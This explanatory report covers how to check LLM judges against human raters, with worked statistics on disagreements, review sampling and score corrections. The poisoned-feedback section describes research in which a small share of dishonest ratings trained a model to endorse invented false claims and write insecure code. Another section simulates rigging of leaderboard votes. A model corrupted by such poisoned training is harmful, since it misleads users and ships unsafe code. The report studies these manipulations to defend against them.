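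Suppose an LLM labels 100 answers "correct". Two careful workers each mark 20 of them as incorrect, including 16 that they both mark, so they agree on 92%. One worker's label for an answer matches the other's label for a random different answer about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Their score is the difference, 92 − 68 = 24 points. A worker who copies the LLM marks all 100 answers as correct. The copied labels match a careful worker's 80% of the time, whether the two labels are for the same answer or different ones, so the score is zero.

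Zhang and colleagues tested the method with simulated cheats on two datasets, and it was the most robust of the methods they compared. It works best when the researcher uses the same LLM as the cheats. It may miss a worker who combines their own judgment with an LLM's on every question.

Honest workers can cause a similar problem if they see an LLM's suggestion first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied 410 annotators and found that an LLM's suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the LLM's. LLMs scored much higher against these labels than against labels people produced without help. Developers should therefore hide a judge's verdicts from the people checking it.

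### Two votes out of 57,477

A few careless votes can decide which model comes first when the leaders are nearly tied. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking to confirm the change. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to change the top model.

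In both votes, one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 had lost to a much lower-ranked model. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it rated the losing one clearly better both times. In one case, a student had asked for C++ projects, and the winning answer suggested AI projects that had little to do with C++.

MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, as saying that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better. The votes look like mistakes, but the method was likely to find surprising votes, because an unexpected loss has a large effect on a model's score. GPT-5.1 also comes from the same company as the model that lost, so it may have favoured a familiar style.

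On MT-Bench, which used expert annotators, the researchers had to remove many more votes to change the leader. MIT News gives 83 of 2,575 and the current version of the paper gives 92 of 3,355, about 3% in both cases. Better raters may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench compared only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead. The close second place did matter on Chatbot Arena, because without the second-placed model the researchers had to remove 38 votes to change the leader instead of two.

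Using an LLM judge didn't solve the problem, because removing 9 of its 49,938 verdicts on Chatbot Arena answers still changed which model ranked first. Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are and having other people review the answers. Deleting every surprising vote would be a worse solution, because a weaker model sometimes gives the better answer.

### Rigged votes

Two teams used simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes to estimate how many rigged votes would change Chatbot Arena's rankings. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), moving a top-five model one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and moving a model near the bottom one place took between 126 and 259. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) also found that hundreds of rigged votes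 could improve a model's rank. In one of its simulations, rigging raised a model by 15 places, while about 27,000 normal votes raised it by only one.

These results show what rigging could do but don't measure how often it happens. Chatbot Arena's operators said in the first of these papers that they knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

The platform's developers worked with the first team on defences. Requiring people to log in makes each account more expensive to obtain, and limiting the votes per account means that a rigger needs more accounts, such as 50 accounts for 1,000 votes if the limit is 20. The platform can also add tests that are hard for bots to pass, but the bot detection in place in October 2024 didn't stop Zhao and colleagues' program from voting on the live site. They chose only ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

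Min and colleagues tested statistical defences against vote rigging. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple form of rigging. A test for unusual voting patterns caught some riggers, but it was much less effective when they behaved more like normal users. Another defence discarded votes against strong favourites. Under its strictest setting, the two best rigging strategies still raised the target model six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest.

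The pattern of flagged cases can provide further evidence. Suppose that one model wrote 10 of the 40 answers in our earlier example. If the rater's 14 flagged cases were spread at random, we would expect three or four of them to involve that model. The chance that all 10 of its answers would be flagged is about 1 in 850,000. But before accusing the rater, the developer should check how often other people's ratings of that model are flagged, because the judge may be biased against its style.

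### Poisoned feedback

Dishonest ratings can also change a model's answers if the developer uses them for training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 2,000 examples of feedback, of which 10% rewarded false claims about invented things, such as an animal called a "wag". In multiple-choice questions, the model then chose the false claim 51–65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a standard benchmark would probably not have revealed the problem.

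Honest feedback didn't dilute the effect much. For false financial news, the model chose the false claim 73% of the time when 100 poisoned ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without any poisoned ratings. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, so a large platform can't assume its honest users will outweigh a few dishonest ones.

The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False claims appeared only after very large amounts of poisoned feedback, and in just 16% of answers when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of answers with only 200 poisoned ratings. A different training method also produced a smaller effect, about 11% on the multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters and could not test the safeguards that commercial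 developers may have.

Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute to training would make this kind of manipulation harder. A judge with access to reliable sources could also help, if the developer groups the flagged cases by claim. Two hundred endorsements of the same false statement would then stand out, even if each came from a different account.

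## When is neither the judge nor the rater wrong?

Sometimes a judge rejects an answer that a rater endorses, and both verdicts are defensible on careful review. The question may have two meanings, or the rubric may not cover the case. The line between two categories may be arbitrary, or the judge and the rater may have assessed different things.

### Conflicts without a mistake

Suppose a user asks for the population of Paris and a chatbot answers "about 11 million". That is roughly right for the urban area, but only about 2.1 million people live within the city limits. A judge that takes "Paris" to mean the city marks the answer wrong, while a user who meant the urban area marks it correct. Both interpretations are ordinary, so rechecking the figures wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

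A vague rubric can have the same effect. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, an LLM judge and a person checked each reference's publication type. The judge treated every mismatch alike, while the person counted related types as a partial match. If the instructions don't say which types are related, both labels are defensible. Such conflicts may also have little effect on the overall result. Replacing the judge's labels with the person's for all 521 fields in the study's sample changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

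Other conflicts arise at the boundary between two categories. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studies how chatbots respond when users challenge their answers. One label records whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. For example, a model might say that vitamin C doesn't prevent colds and, when the user objects, reply that it doesn't for most people but may help marathon runners. One person could call the claim maintained because the advice to an ordinary user is the same, while another could call it modified because it now has an exception. The reply doesn't determine how big an exception has to be before the label changes.

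A user and a judge can disagree without either being wrong when the user rates usefulness and the judge rates truth. For example, a chatbot might fix a spreadsheet formula but give a false explanation of what was wrong with it. The user clicks thumbs-up because the spreadsheet works, while a judge instructed to check every factual claim marks the answer incorrect.

### Letting raters mark every reasonable rating

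Rating indeterminacy differs from ordinary disagreement because a single person can consider two ratings of the same item reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when developers ignore this problem.

Most rating forms use forced choice, where the rater must pick one option. The alternative is a response set, where the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. Suppose 20% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 50% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% think both are. If the last group chooses at random under forced choice, 35% of all raters will pick "toxic", compared with 50% who will mark it in a response set.

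A developer who sees only the 35% can't work out the 50%, because the forced-choice result would be the same if 35% of raters accepted only "toxic" and 65% accepted only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information is lost unless the form has an option for every combination of reasonable answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

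The loss can change which judge looks best. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clearly harmless, 20 are clearly toxic, and 20 could reasonably get either label. When people have to choose, they call those 20 harmless. Judge A accepts both labels for these 20 but picks "toxic" when it has to choose. Judge B accepts only "harmless".

| How people and judges rate | Judge A matches people on | Judge B matches people on |
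|---|---|---|
| One label per comment | 80% | 100% |
| Every reasonable label | 100% | 80% |

A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic should use judge A, but judge B would score better on the usual test.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with nine commercial LLMs as judges. They chose judges by various measures of agreement, then checked how well each one reproduced people's decisions about what to filter out or their estimates of how common a property was. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets. In their toxicity results, which cover eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering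 decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

These figures depend on an assumption about how often a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They tried a range of values for this probability, based on how the LLMs behaved. When it was below about 0.2, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of ratings instead of the majority label, did almost as well as response sets. On some tasks, both approaches chose the same judge. The effect is therefore probably small for factual questions where most people can see only one reasonable verdict.

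Response sets require more thought from raters, but a developer may not need many. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked nearly as well as having response sets for every item. Response sets also suit flagged cases. If the rater marks only "correct" and the judge marks both "correct" and "incorrect", their verdicts are compatible, but if the judge marks only "incorrect", they still disagree.

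### When two people disagree as much as a person and the judge

Few datasets contain response sets, but many contain labels from two people for the same items. If two careful people agree with each other no more than a person agrees with the judge, the task may be unclear.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether chatbots give up a position when a user challenges it with philosophical arguments, such as the claim that a model has no lasting self and so can't have lasting commitments. GPT-4o judged whether each model had held its position, partly given in or fully given in, and two people labelled 30 of the responses. On whether a model had held its position or given in, kappa was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405–0.469 between a person and the judge.

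Au and Noronha blame the unclear boundary more than the judge, and the conflicts fit this explanation. In a larger set of 152 responses, the judge and a person disagreed on 58, and in 54 of those they chose neighbouring labels, such as "held" and "partly gave in". But the kappa between the two people is based on only 30 responses and has a margin of error of about 0.3, so they might actually agree much better with each other than with the judge.

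Alnasser and colleagues found similar agreement on claim outcomes. Kappa was 0.54 between two experts on 100 responses and 0.52 between one expert and the judge on 320. Both figures rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced". This suggests that the judge was about as good as a second expert and that the finer labels caused much of the disagreement.

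The two experts chose the same label for 69 of the 100 shared responses, but the judge matched only 31 of those 69 (44.9%). Some of the experts' agreement was chance, but ambiguity is still a poor explanation for most of the judge's 38 mismatches. With the merged labels, the judge matched 85.2% of the labels that the experts agreed on, so it mainly had trouble judging how far a model had revised its claim.

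These 100 responses may have been unusually hard for the judge. Even if it matched the first expert on all 31 responses where the experts disagreed, it would have matched that expert on only 62% of the 100, compared with 70.9% of the full 320. Two similar kappas can therefore come from very different errors. Before attributing disagreement to the task, a developer should check whether the judge disagrees with people on the same items where people disagree with each other.

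This was true of the political texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The 13 models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided the human coders. Unclear texts would produce this pattern, but so could texts that are merely difficult.

Conflicts can also cluster in one category. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a judge agreed with a human rater on 35 of the 38 responses the rater labeled compliance, but on only 5 of the 27 the rater labeled "safe help". The "safe help" responses account for 22 of the 33 conflicts in the sample, so the judge and the rater probably applied different definitions of that category. With only one human rater, we can't tell whether other people would agree with the rater or the judge.

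Low agreement between people can also come from careless work. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the crowd workers barely agreed with one another, but two experts could settle most of the disputed examples by discussing them.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) tries to separate the two causes. After researchers have established the correct labels, two new people with relevant expertise label a small sample, following the same instructions as the LLM with no time limit. The method uses their systematic mistakes to estimate how much of the LLM's error comes from the task. The paper acknowledges that random slips could still distort this estimate.

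### Questions with a checkable answer

Ambiguity explains much less of the disagreement when someone can look up the answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested whether models invent things when they write code. The judge and the human labels agreed on the outcome for 94% of 138 responses, with a kappa of 0.91. Most of the disagreements involved a function that the model had invented for a real software package. Whether a function exists is a matter of fact, so either the judge or the human label was wrong in those cases.

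The researchers also labelled the model's behaviour in the 42 responses that both sides called hallucinations. Agreement was only 67%, although these were the same kind of responses. The 94% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers rechecked their own labels only where those differed from the judge's.

Facts can be less clear-cut than code. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), human and judge labels matched on all 200 examples in one test but on 83.3% in another, which included facts that could be ambiguous or change over time. The second test used three labels, which may also have lowered agreement.

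The share of unclear cases also varies between benchmarks. When reviewers rechecked GPT-6 Astra's conflicts with benchmark labels, they found no clear answer for most of those on JudgeBench, but a clear answer for nearly all of those on HaluEval.

Calling a conflict subjective can therefore become an excuse for ignoring errors. The LMArena user who voted for the answer about cake pans may have preferred its style, but the two pans still hold different amounts of batter. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) includes one task that does depend on taste, in which raters scored invented acronyms by how funny they found them. But the paper's main finding is that users' ratings of LLMs reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Someone who gives a wrong answer a high score because they expected the model to be good is making a mistake rather than interpreting the question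 differently.

One way to test whether ambiguity explains a disagreement is to write down the reading that would make each verdict right, then add one of those readings to the question. If the Paris question specifies "within the city limits", the user and the judge should both reject 11 million. If they still disagree, at least one of them has probably made a mistake.

### How many raters are enough?

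Rewriting questions takes time, and the second reading isn't always obvious. Extra ratings can help show whether an item is ambiguous, if the raters work separately and don't see the judge's verdict. Ratings of an ambiguous item should stay divided however many people the developer asks, whereas a mistaken rating of a clear item should be an exception.

To see how many raters this takes, assume that each rater gets a clear item right 90% of the time and that an ambiguous item divides people evenly. The developer calls an item clear if enough of the ratings agree:

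| Raters | Ratings that must agree | Clear items called clear | Ambiguous items called clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 25% |
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 38% |
| 11 | 9 | 91% | 7% |
| 21 | 16 | 99% | 3% |

Panels of three or five raters are often misleading, while eleven raters can distinguish the two kinds of item fairly well. Items that split people 70 to 30 would need more than eleven.

Suppose the first rater in a flagged case endorsed the answer and the developer asks ten more people. If all ten reject it, the first rating was probably a mistake. If all ten endorse it, the judge is probably wrong, unless the answer is persuasive enough to fool everyone. If five endorse it and five reject it, the item may be ambiguous or just hard. In the reading test by Wen and colleagues, eleven hurried raters would often have split on questions that the full passage settled. If the item was only hard,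 giving the raters the source and enough time should lead them to agree.

Research on comparing models also supports using more than a handful of raters per item in some cases. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google, simulated comparisons between two models using patterns from five real sets of human ratings. It varied both the total number of ratings and the number of raters per item. Every dataset needed at most 1,000 ratings in total on at least one measure, and this smallest budget almost always involved more than ten raters per item.

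The number depends on what the developer measures. The table shows the smallest budget that reliably separated the two models, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget:

| Dataset | Comparing majority votes | Comparing the full spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
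| Offensive language | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Rating more items was usually better than adding raters for majority votes, but many raters per item worked better for the full spread of ratings. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few to capture how much people differ.

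These numbers have limitations. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments, which can't represent everything people post. Pandita and colleagues didn't collect new ratings to test their results, and their aim was to compare models, not diagnose single items. A related paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), found that developers need larger budgets once they account for differences in how individual raters behave.

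How a developer combines the ratings also matters. The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates raters' error rates, assumes that every item has one true label, so on an ambiguous item it would count some reasonable ratings as mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) instead uses the spread of human ratings as the target.

LLMs would be cheaper than extra human judges, but they can miss the items that people dispute. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones. Human judges didn't support the official label for 5.5% of the pairs, and a panel of LLMs found only about 11% of those pairs. Other set-ups found up to 52% but raised more false alarms. None of the seven set-ups was worth more than one human judge.

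## How should flagged cases be sampled, reviewed and counted?

To find out who was right in a flagged case, a developer needs an independent reviewer to check the answer. The reviewer also needs to check some of the answers on which the judge and rater agreed, because checking only the disagreements makes both the judge and the raters look more accurate than they are.

### A review, step by step

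1. Sort the answers into the four cells and draw a random sample from each one. Cases that someone picked because they looked interesting can't show how common an error is.
2. Mix the samples together and remove both verdicts and the judge's reasoning. A reviewer who receives only flagged cases can guess that a person liked each answer and the judge didn't. Leave in any earlier conversation that the reviewer needs to understand the request.
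3. Give the answers to someone who knows the subject and had no part in rating them or building the judge. This person needs time and a way to check, such as the source documents or a computer to run the code.
4. Let the reviewer say that both verdicts are defensible, or that the evidence doesn't settle the question. They also need a "both wrong" option when there are more than two possible labels. If the rater says that a source fully supports a claim and the judge says that it gives no support, the truth may be that it supports half of the claim.
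5. Once the reviewer has recorded a verdict, show them the other two and have them write down what caused each error. If they change their mind, keep both of their verdicts.
6. Repair whatever causes the most errors, then test the repair on new answers from all four cells.

The recorded causes point to different repairs:

| What the reviewer finds | Likely repair |
|---|---|
| The reference answer is wrong or out of date | Correct it and rerun the judge on every answer to that question |
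| A correct answer has less detail than the rubric demands | State in the rubric how much detail the question needs |
| The judge can't solve this kind of question | Supply verified references, or leave these questions to people |
| The rater couldn't check the answer | Provide sources and more time, or use experts |
| The rater scored usefulness instead of truth | Ask about the two separately |
| The question has two reasonable readings | Reword it, or accept both labels |

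A repair can reduce the number of flagged cases and still do harm. Suppose a looser rubric cuts the judge's wrongful rejections from 10% to 5% of correct answers but raises its wrongful acceptances from 15% to 30% of incorrect ones. In the 10,000-answer example, flagged cases would fall from 1,400 to 920, but the number of wrong answers that both the judge and the raters accept would rise from 120 to 240.

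### Why the reviewer should work blind

Many evaluation tools show a person the judge's score and ask them to correct it if they disagree. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues against this, citing a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment before giving their own usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. The TREC assessors also agreed with GPT-4o more often when they could see its label. If a developer then uses the corrections to improve the judge, they are partly fitting it to its own scores.

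Blind review has problems too. According to the essay, people struggle to sum up a long answer in a single score, and they revise their criteria as they grade. A developer can reduce this drift by having reviewers practise on a few answers and agree on the criteria before the review begins. Having them grade some early answers again at the end would show whether their criteria still changed.

The essay's solution is to have experts list the facts a good answer must contain and have an LLM check each answer for them. This should work well for questions with a predictable set of facts, but a correct answer that uses an unexpected approach could fail the check. People who are developing this method wrote the essay, which gives no results comparing the method with blind review.

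### Why a second LLM shouldn't have the final say

A second LLM could review all 1,400 flagged cases cheaply, but it would probably share many of the judge's mistakes. Suppose it behaves like the related judge in the earlier example, repeating 80% of the wrongful rejections and 95% of the rightful ones. It would agree with the judge in 576 of the 720 cases where the judge is wrong and 646 of the 680 where the judge is right. The judge would appear to be wrong in 13% of flagged cases, when the true figure is 51%.

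The FDA gives a similar warning about medical tests. If the method that settles disagreements is not itself a reliable standard, its results are of little or no use for judging how well the new test performs. Repeating one of the original tests doesn't help either.

An LLM can still help in a review by finding the relevant passage in a source, writing tests for a program or sorting the reviewer's notes by cause. A person can check each of these outputs without trusting the model's verdict.

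### What happens if we recheck only the disagreements

In medical testing, people call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new test with an older one, uses a third test wherever the two disagree, and corrects the results. It doesn't recheck the cases where the two tests agree, which amounts to assuming that both were right.

Suppose a perfect reviewer does the same with the 10,000 answers. The reviewer checks the 2,300 disagreements and labels every one correctly. The 6,600 answers that both sides accept all count as correct, although 120 are wrong. The 1,100 that both reject all count as incorrect, although 80 are right. The number of incorrect answers therefore appears to be:

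1,100 (both reject) + 680 (only the rater accepts) + 180 (only the judge accepts) = 1,960

The judge rejected the first two groups, and the raters rejected the first and the third:

| | Real value | After rechecking only disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's specificity | 1,700 / 2,000 = 85% | 1,780 / 1,960 = 90.8% |
| Raters' specificity | 1,200 / 2,000 = 60% | 1,280 / 1,960 = 65.3% |

The judge and the raters both look better than they are because their shared mistakes now count as successes. The overestimate grows as they share more mistakes. With the overlap from the earlier example, where covariance was at half its maximum for both correct and incorrect answers, the judge's specificity would appear to be 96% instead of 85%, and the raters' would appear to be 74% instead of 60%.

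The FDA gives a medical example with 220 people. A new test and an older one disagree on nine of them, and a reliable third test matches the new one in eight. If the older test's results for those nine people are corrected to match the third test, the two tests seem to agree on 99.5% of people instead of 95.9%, and the new test seems to find 45 of 46 cases of the disease, or 98%. But using the third test on everyone shows that the other two were both wrong about seven people, so the new test actually found 44 of 51 cases, or 86%.

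Correcting results this way can only raise the apparent agreement, even if the third test is worthless. If a coin flip settled the 2,300 disagreements in the 10,000-answer example, the judge's agreement with the corrected human labels would rise from 77% to about 88.5%.

Laboratories have published results of this kind. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* compared a new test for a different bacterium, *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, with an existing one. Sensitivity was 91% and specificity 96%, and both became 100% after a third test on the disputed samples. Oddly, the corrected table also contains 14 positive samples, although only 13 had tested positive on either of the first two tests.

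Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the method usually makes a test look better than it is. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) were less critical of its use with chlamydia tests. They found that the error in specificity was small, and generally smaller than if the laboratory had relied on the older test alone, but that estimates of sensitivity were less dependable. Hadgu, in *Discrepant analysis* (2001), rejected the method outright, partly because the new test's own results are used to help determine what counts as the truth.

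The milder conclusion probably doesn't apply to LLM judges, because it concerned an older test that rarely gave false positives, whereas raters often endorse wrong answers.

Reviewing disagreements alone is still enough to estimate how often the judge is wrong in flagged cases. It also gives the difference in accuracy between the judge and the raters, because wherever the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong. In the example, the judge is right in 1,400 of the 2,300 disagreements and the raters in 900, so the judge's accuracy is (1,400 − 900) / 10,000 = 5 percentage points higher. This matches the true accuracies of 89% and 84%.

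*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a recent study of a test for respiratory infections, takes a more careful approach. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disputes. The researchers reported this but didn't change any results, because the third test could be wrong and they had used it only on disputed samples.

### Weighting the samples

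To estimate the real error rates, the developer multiplies the share of correct answers in each sample by the size of the cell it came from. Suppose the reviewer checks 200 answers from each cell:

| Cell | Answers | Correct, out of 200 reviewed | Estimated correct | Estimated incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 6,600 | 196 | 6,468 | 132 |
| Only the rater accepts (flagged) | 1,400 | 103 | 721 | 679 |
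| Only the judge accepts | 900 | 160 | 720 | 180 |
| Both reject | 1,100 | 14 | 77 | 1,023 |

An estimated 2,014 answers are incorrect, and the judge rejected 679 + 1,023 = 1,702 of them. Its estimated specificity is therefore 84.5%, close to the true 85%. The raters' estimated specificity is (180 + 1,023) / 2,014 = 59.7%.

The weights are essential because disagreements are heavily overrepresented among the 800 reviews. If the developer pooled the reviews without weights, only 59% of the answers would seem correct instead of 80%, and the judge's sensitivity would seem to be 75% instead of 90%.

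The judge was wrong in 103 of the 200 flagged cases, or 51.5%. The standard error, which measures how much such a figure varies from one random sample to another, is:

√(0.515 × 0.485 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 45% to 58%. We can't tell from this sample whether the judge or the rater is wrong more often, but we can rule out that nearly all flagged cases are careless clicks. With only 50 reviews, the standard error would be 7 points.

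Reviewing another 200 flagged cases would narrow that interval but barely change the standard error of the judge's specificity, which is about 2.9 points with 200 reviews per cell. Reviewing another 200 answers that both the judge and the raters accepted would reduce it to 2.2 points. In a sample of 200 such answers, each wrong one represents 33 answers in the full data, so finding one more or one fewer changes the specificity estimate substantially.

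Reviewers' own mistakes also matter most in this cell. If a reviewer is right 95% of the time, they would reject about 5% of the good answers, and the developer would estimate that judge and raters had both accepted about 440 wrong answers instead of 120. A second reviewer can check every answer from this cell that the first one rejects. If the developer counts an answer as wrong only when both reviewers reject it, and their mistakes are independent, the estimate falls to about 125.

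The FDA advises against dropping unclear cases and suggests calculating the results twice, counting them first one way and then the other. Suppose the judge is wrong in 95 of 200 flagged cases, the rater is wrong in 85, and 20 have no clear answer. The judge's share of the errors is 47.5% if the unclear cases all count as rater errors and 57.5% if they all count as judge errors, before allowing for sampling error.

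### Estimating error rates without verified answers

If developers have thousands of ratings and no verified answers, statistical methods can estimate the error rates of the judge and the human raters from their pattern of agreement, but only under strong assumptions.

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, does this when several people or models have labelled the same answers. The usual procedure has four steps:

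1. Guess the true label of each answer, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate the base rate and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Return to the second step with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct now counts as 0.7 of a correct answer and 0.3 of an incorrect one.

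Suppose two raters and the judge label all 10,000 answers, with the same error rates as before and independent mistakes. In the majority vote, the two raters can outvote the judge, so the raters look too good at first:

| | Estimated specificity of the raters | Estimated chance that an answer is correct if both raters endorse it and the judge rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 72.7% | 87% |
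| Second round | 67.2% | 83% |
| Third round | 65.3% | 81% |
| True value | 60% | 70% |

With enough data and enough rounds, the estimates should approach the true values. The method needs at least three labellers here, because two labellers leave five unknowns (the base rate, two sensitivities and two specificities) but provide only three independent numbers. There are four possible pairs of labels, and their shares must add up to 100%, so any three shares determine the fourth.

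The Hui–Walter method, from 1980, needs only two labellers because it uses two groups of answers with different base rates, such as an easy subject and a hard one. Each group provides three independent numbers, which makes six in total. The six unknowns are the base rate of each group and the four error rates, which are the same in both groups.

That last condition is doubtful for LLM judges. If a judge is worse at grading questions it can't solve, it will probably have different error rates on the hard subject. A developer might do better to compare two models' answers to the same questions, but the judge's error rates may also differ between the two models.

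Both methods also assume conditional independence. Suppose the second rater in the Dawid–Skene example is the first rater using another account. The two always agree, so the method estimates that both are perfect and counts every disagreement with the judge as the judge's error. Its estimate of the judge's specificity is then 55% instead of 85%.

The Hui–Walter method can make the judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.8 and 0.5, and the judge and raters share errors as in the overlap example above. The method would estimate the judge's specificity at 93%, when it is actually 85%. In the group with the higher base rate, it would estimate that the judge was wrong in 14% of flagged cases, when the real figure is 38%. These estimates fit all six observed numbers exactly, so the developer could not detect the error from the data.

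The FDA raises the same concern about this family of methods, known as latent class models. Different models can fit the data equally well yet give very different error rates, so the FDA recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions. Even a small verified sample would help show which assumptions are wrong.

### Correcting the judge's overall score

Many developers mainly want to know what share of a model's answers are correct. In the 10,000-answer example, the judge accepts 75%, but 80% are correct. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening, corrects the raw figure using the judge's error rates:

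share correct = (share the judge accepts + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.75 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. Dividing by a J close to 0 turns small mistakes in the error rates into large mistakes in the result.

The correction can be fragile even with a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 verified pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then applied the correction formula to its verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

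If 5% of those pairs were really similar, the model would label about 7.4% as similar, and the formula would correct this to 5%. But if the model had made five errors on the 94 dissimilar pairs instead of three, the formula would correct the same 7.4% to only 2.5%. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates and a random selection of papers.

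Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is an alternative that doesn't need separate error rates. A reviewer checks a random sample, and the developer measures how far off the judge's acceptance rate is in that sample:

share correct = share the judge accepts overall + (share correct in the sample − share the judge accepts in the sample)

Suppose the reviewer finds that 158 of the 200 sampled answers are correct, and the judge accepts 149 of the 200. The judge's rate is 4.5 points too low in the sample, so the developer adds 4.5 points to the judge's overall rate of 75% and gets 79.5%.

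A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are a poor guide to the truth. It starts from the reviewer's 79% and adjusts it only if the judge accepts a different share of the sample than of the other answers:

share correct = share correct in the sample + λ × (share the judge accepts elsewhere − share the judge accepts in the sample)

The best value of λ here is about 0.63, which gives 79% + 0.63 × 0.5% = 79.3%. If the judge's verdicts were random, λ would be close to 0, and the developer would use the reviewer's figure.

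Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods and proved that, with large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Their formulas and the rates from our example give these standard errors for 200 randomly chosen verified answers:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's 200 labels alone | 2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.0 points |
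| PPI | 2.4 points |
| PPI++ | 2.1 points |

The developer would do slightly worse using Rogan–Gladen than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Rogan–Gladen does better when the base rate changes. Suppose a new model gets 95% of answers right and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge now accepts 86.25%, and the formula gives (0.8625 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 95%. PPI with the old sample would add the same 4.5-point correction as before and give about 91%. Using PPI properly would require a new sample from the new model.

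### When a correction makes things worse

Reusing the old error rates is risky if the judge treats the two models differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on questions with known answers, using Mistral Large to judge Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen |
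|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points |
| PPI++, separate sample for each model | +14.9 points |
| Truth | +4.8 points |

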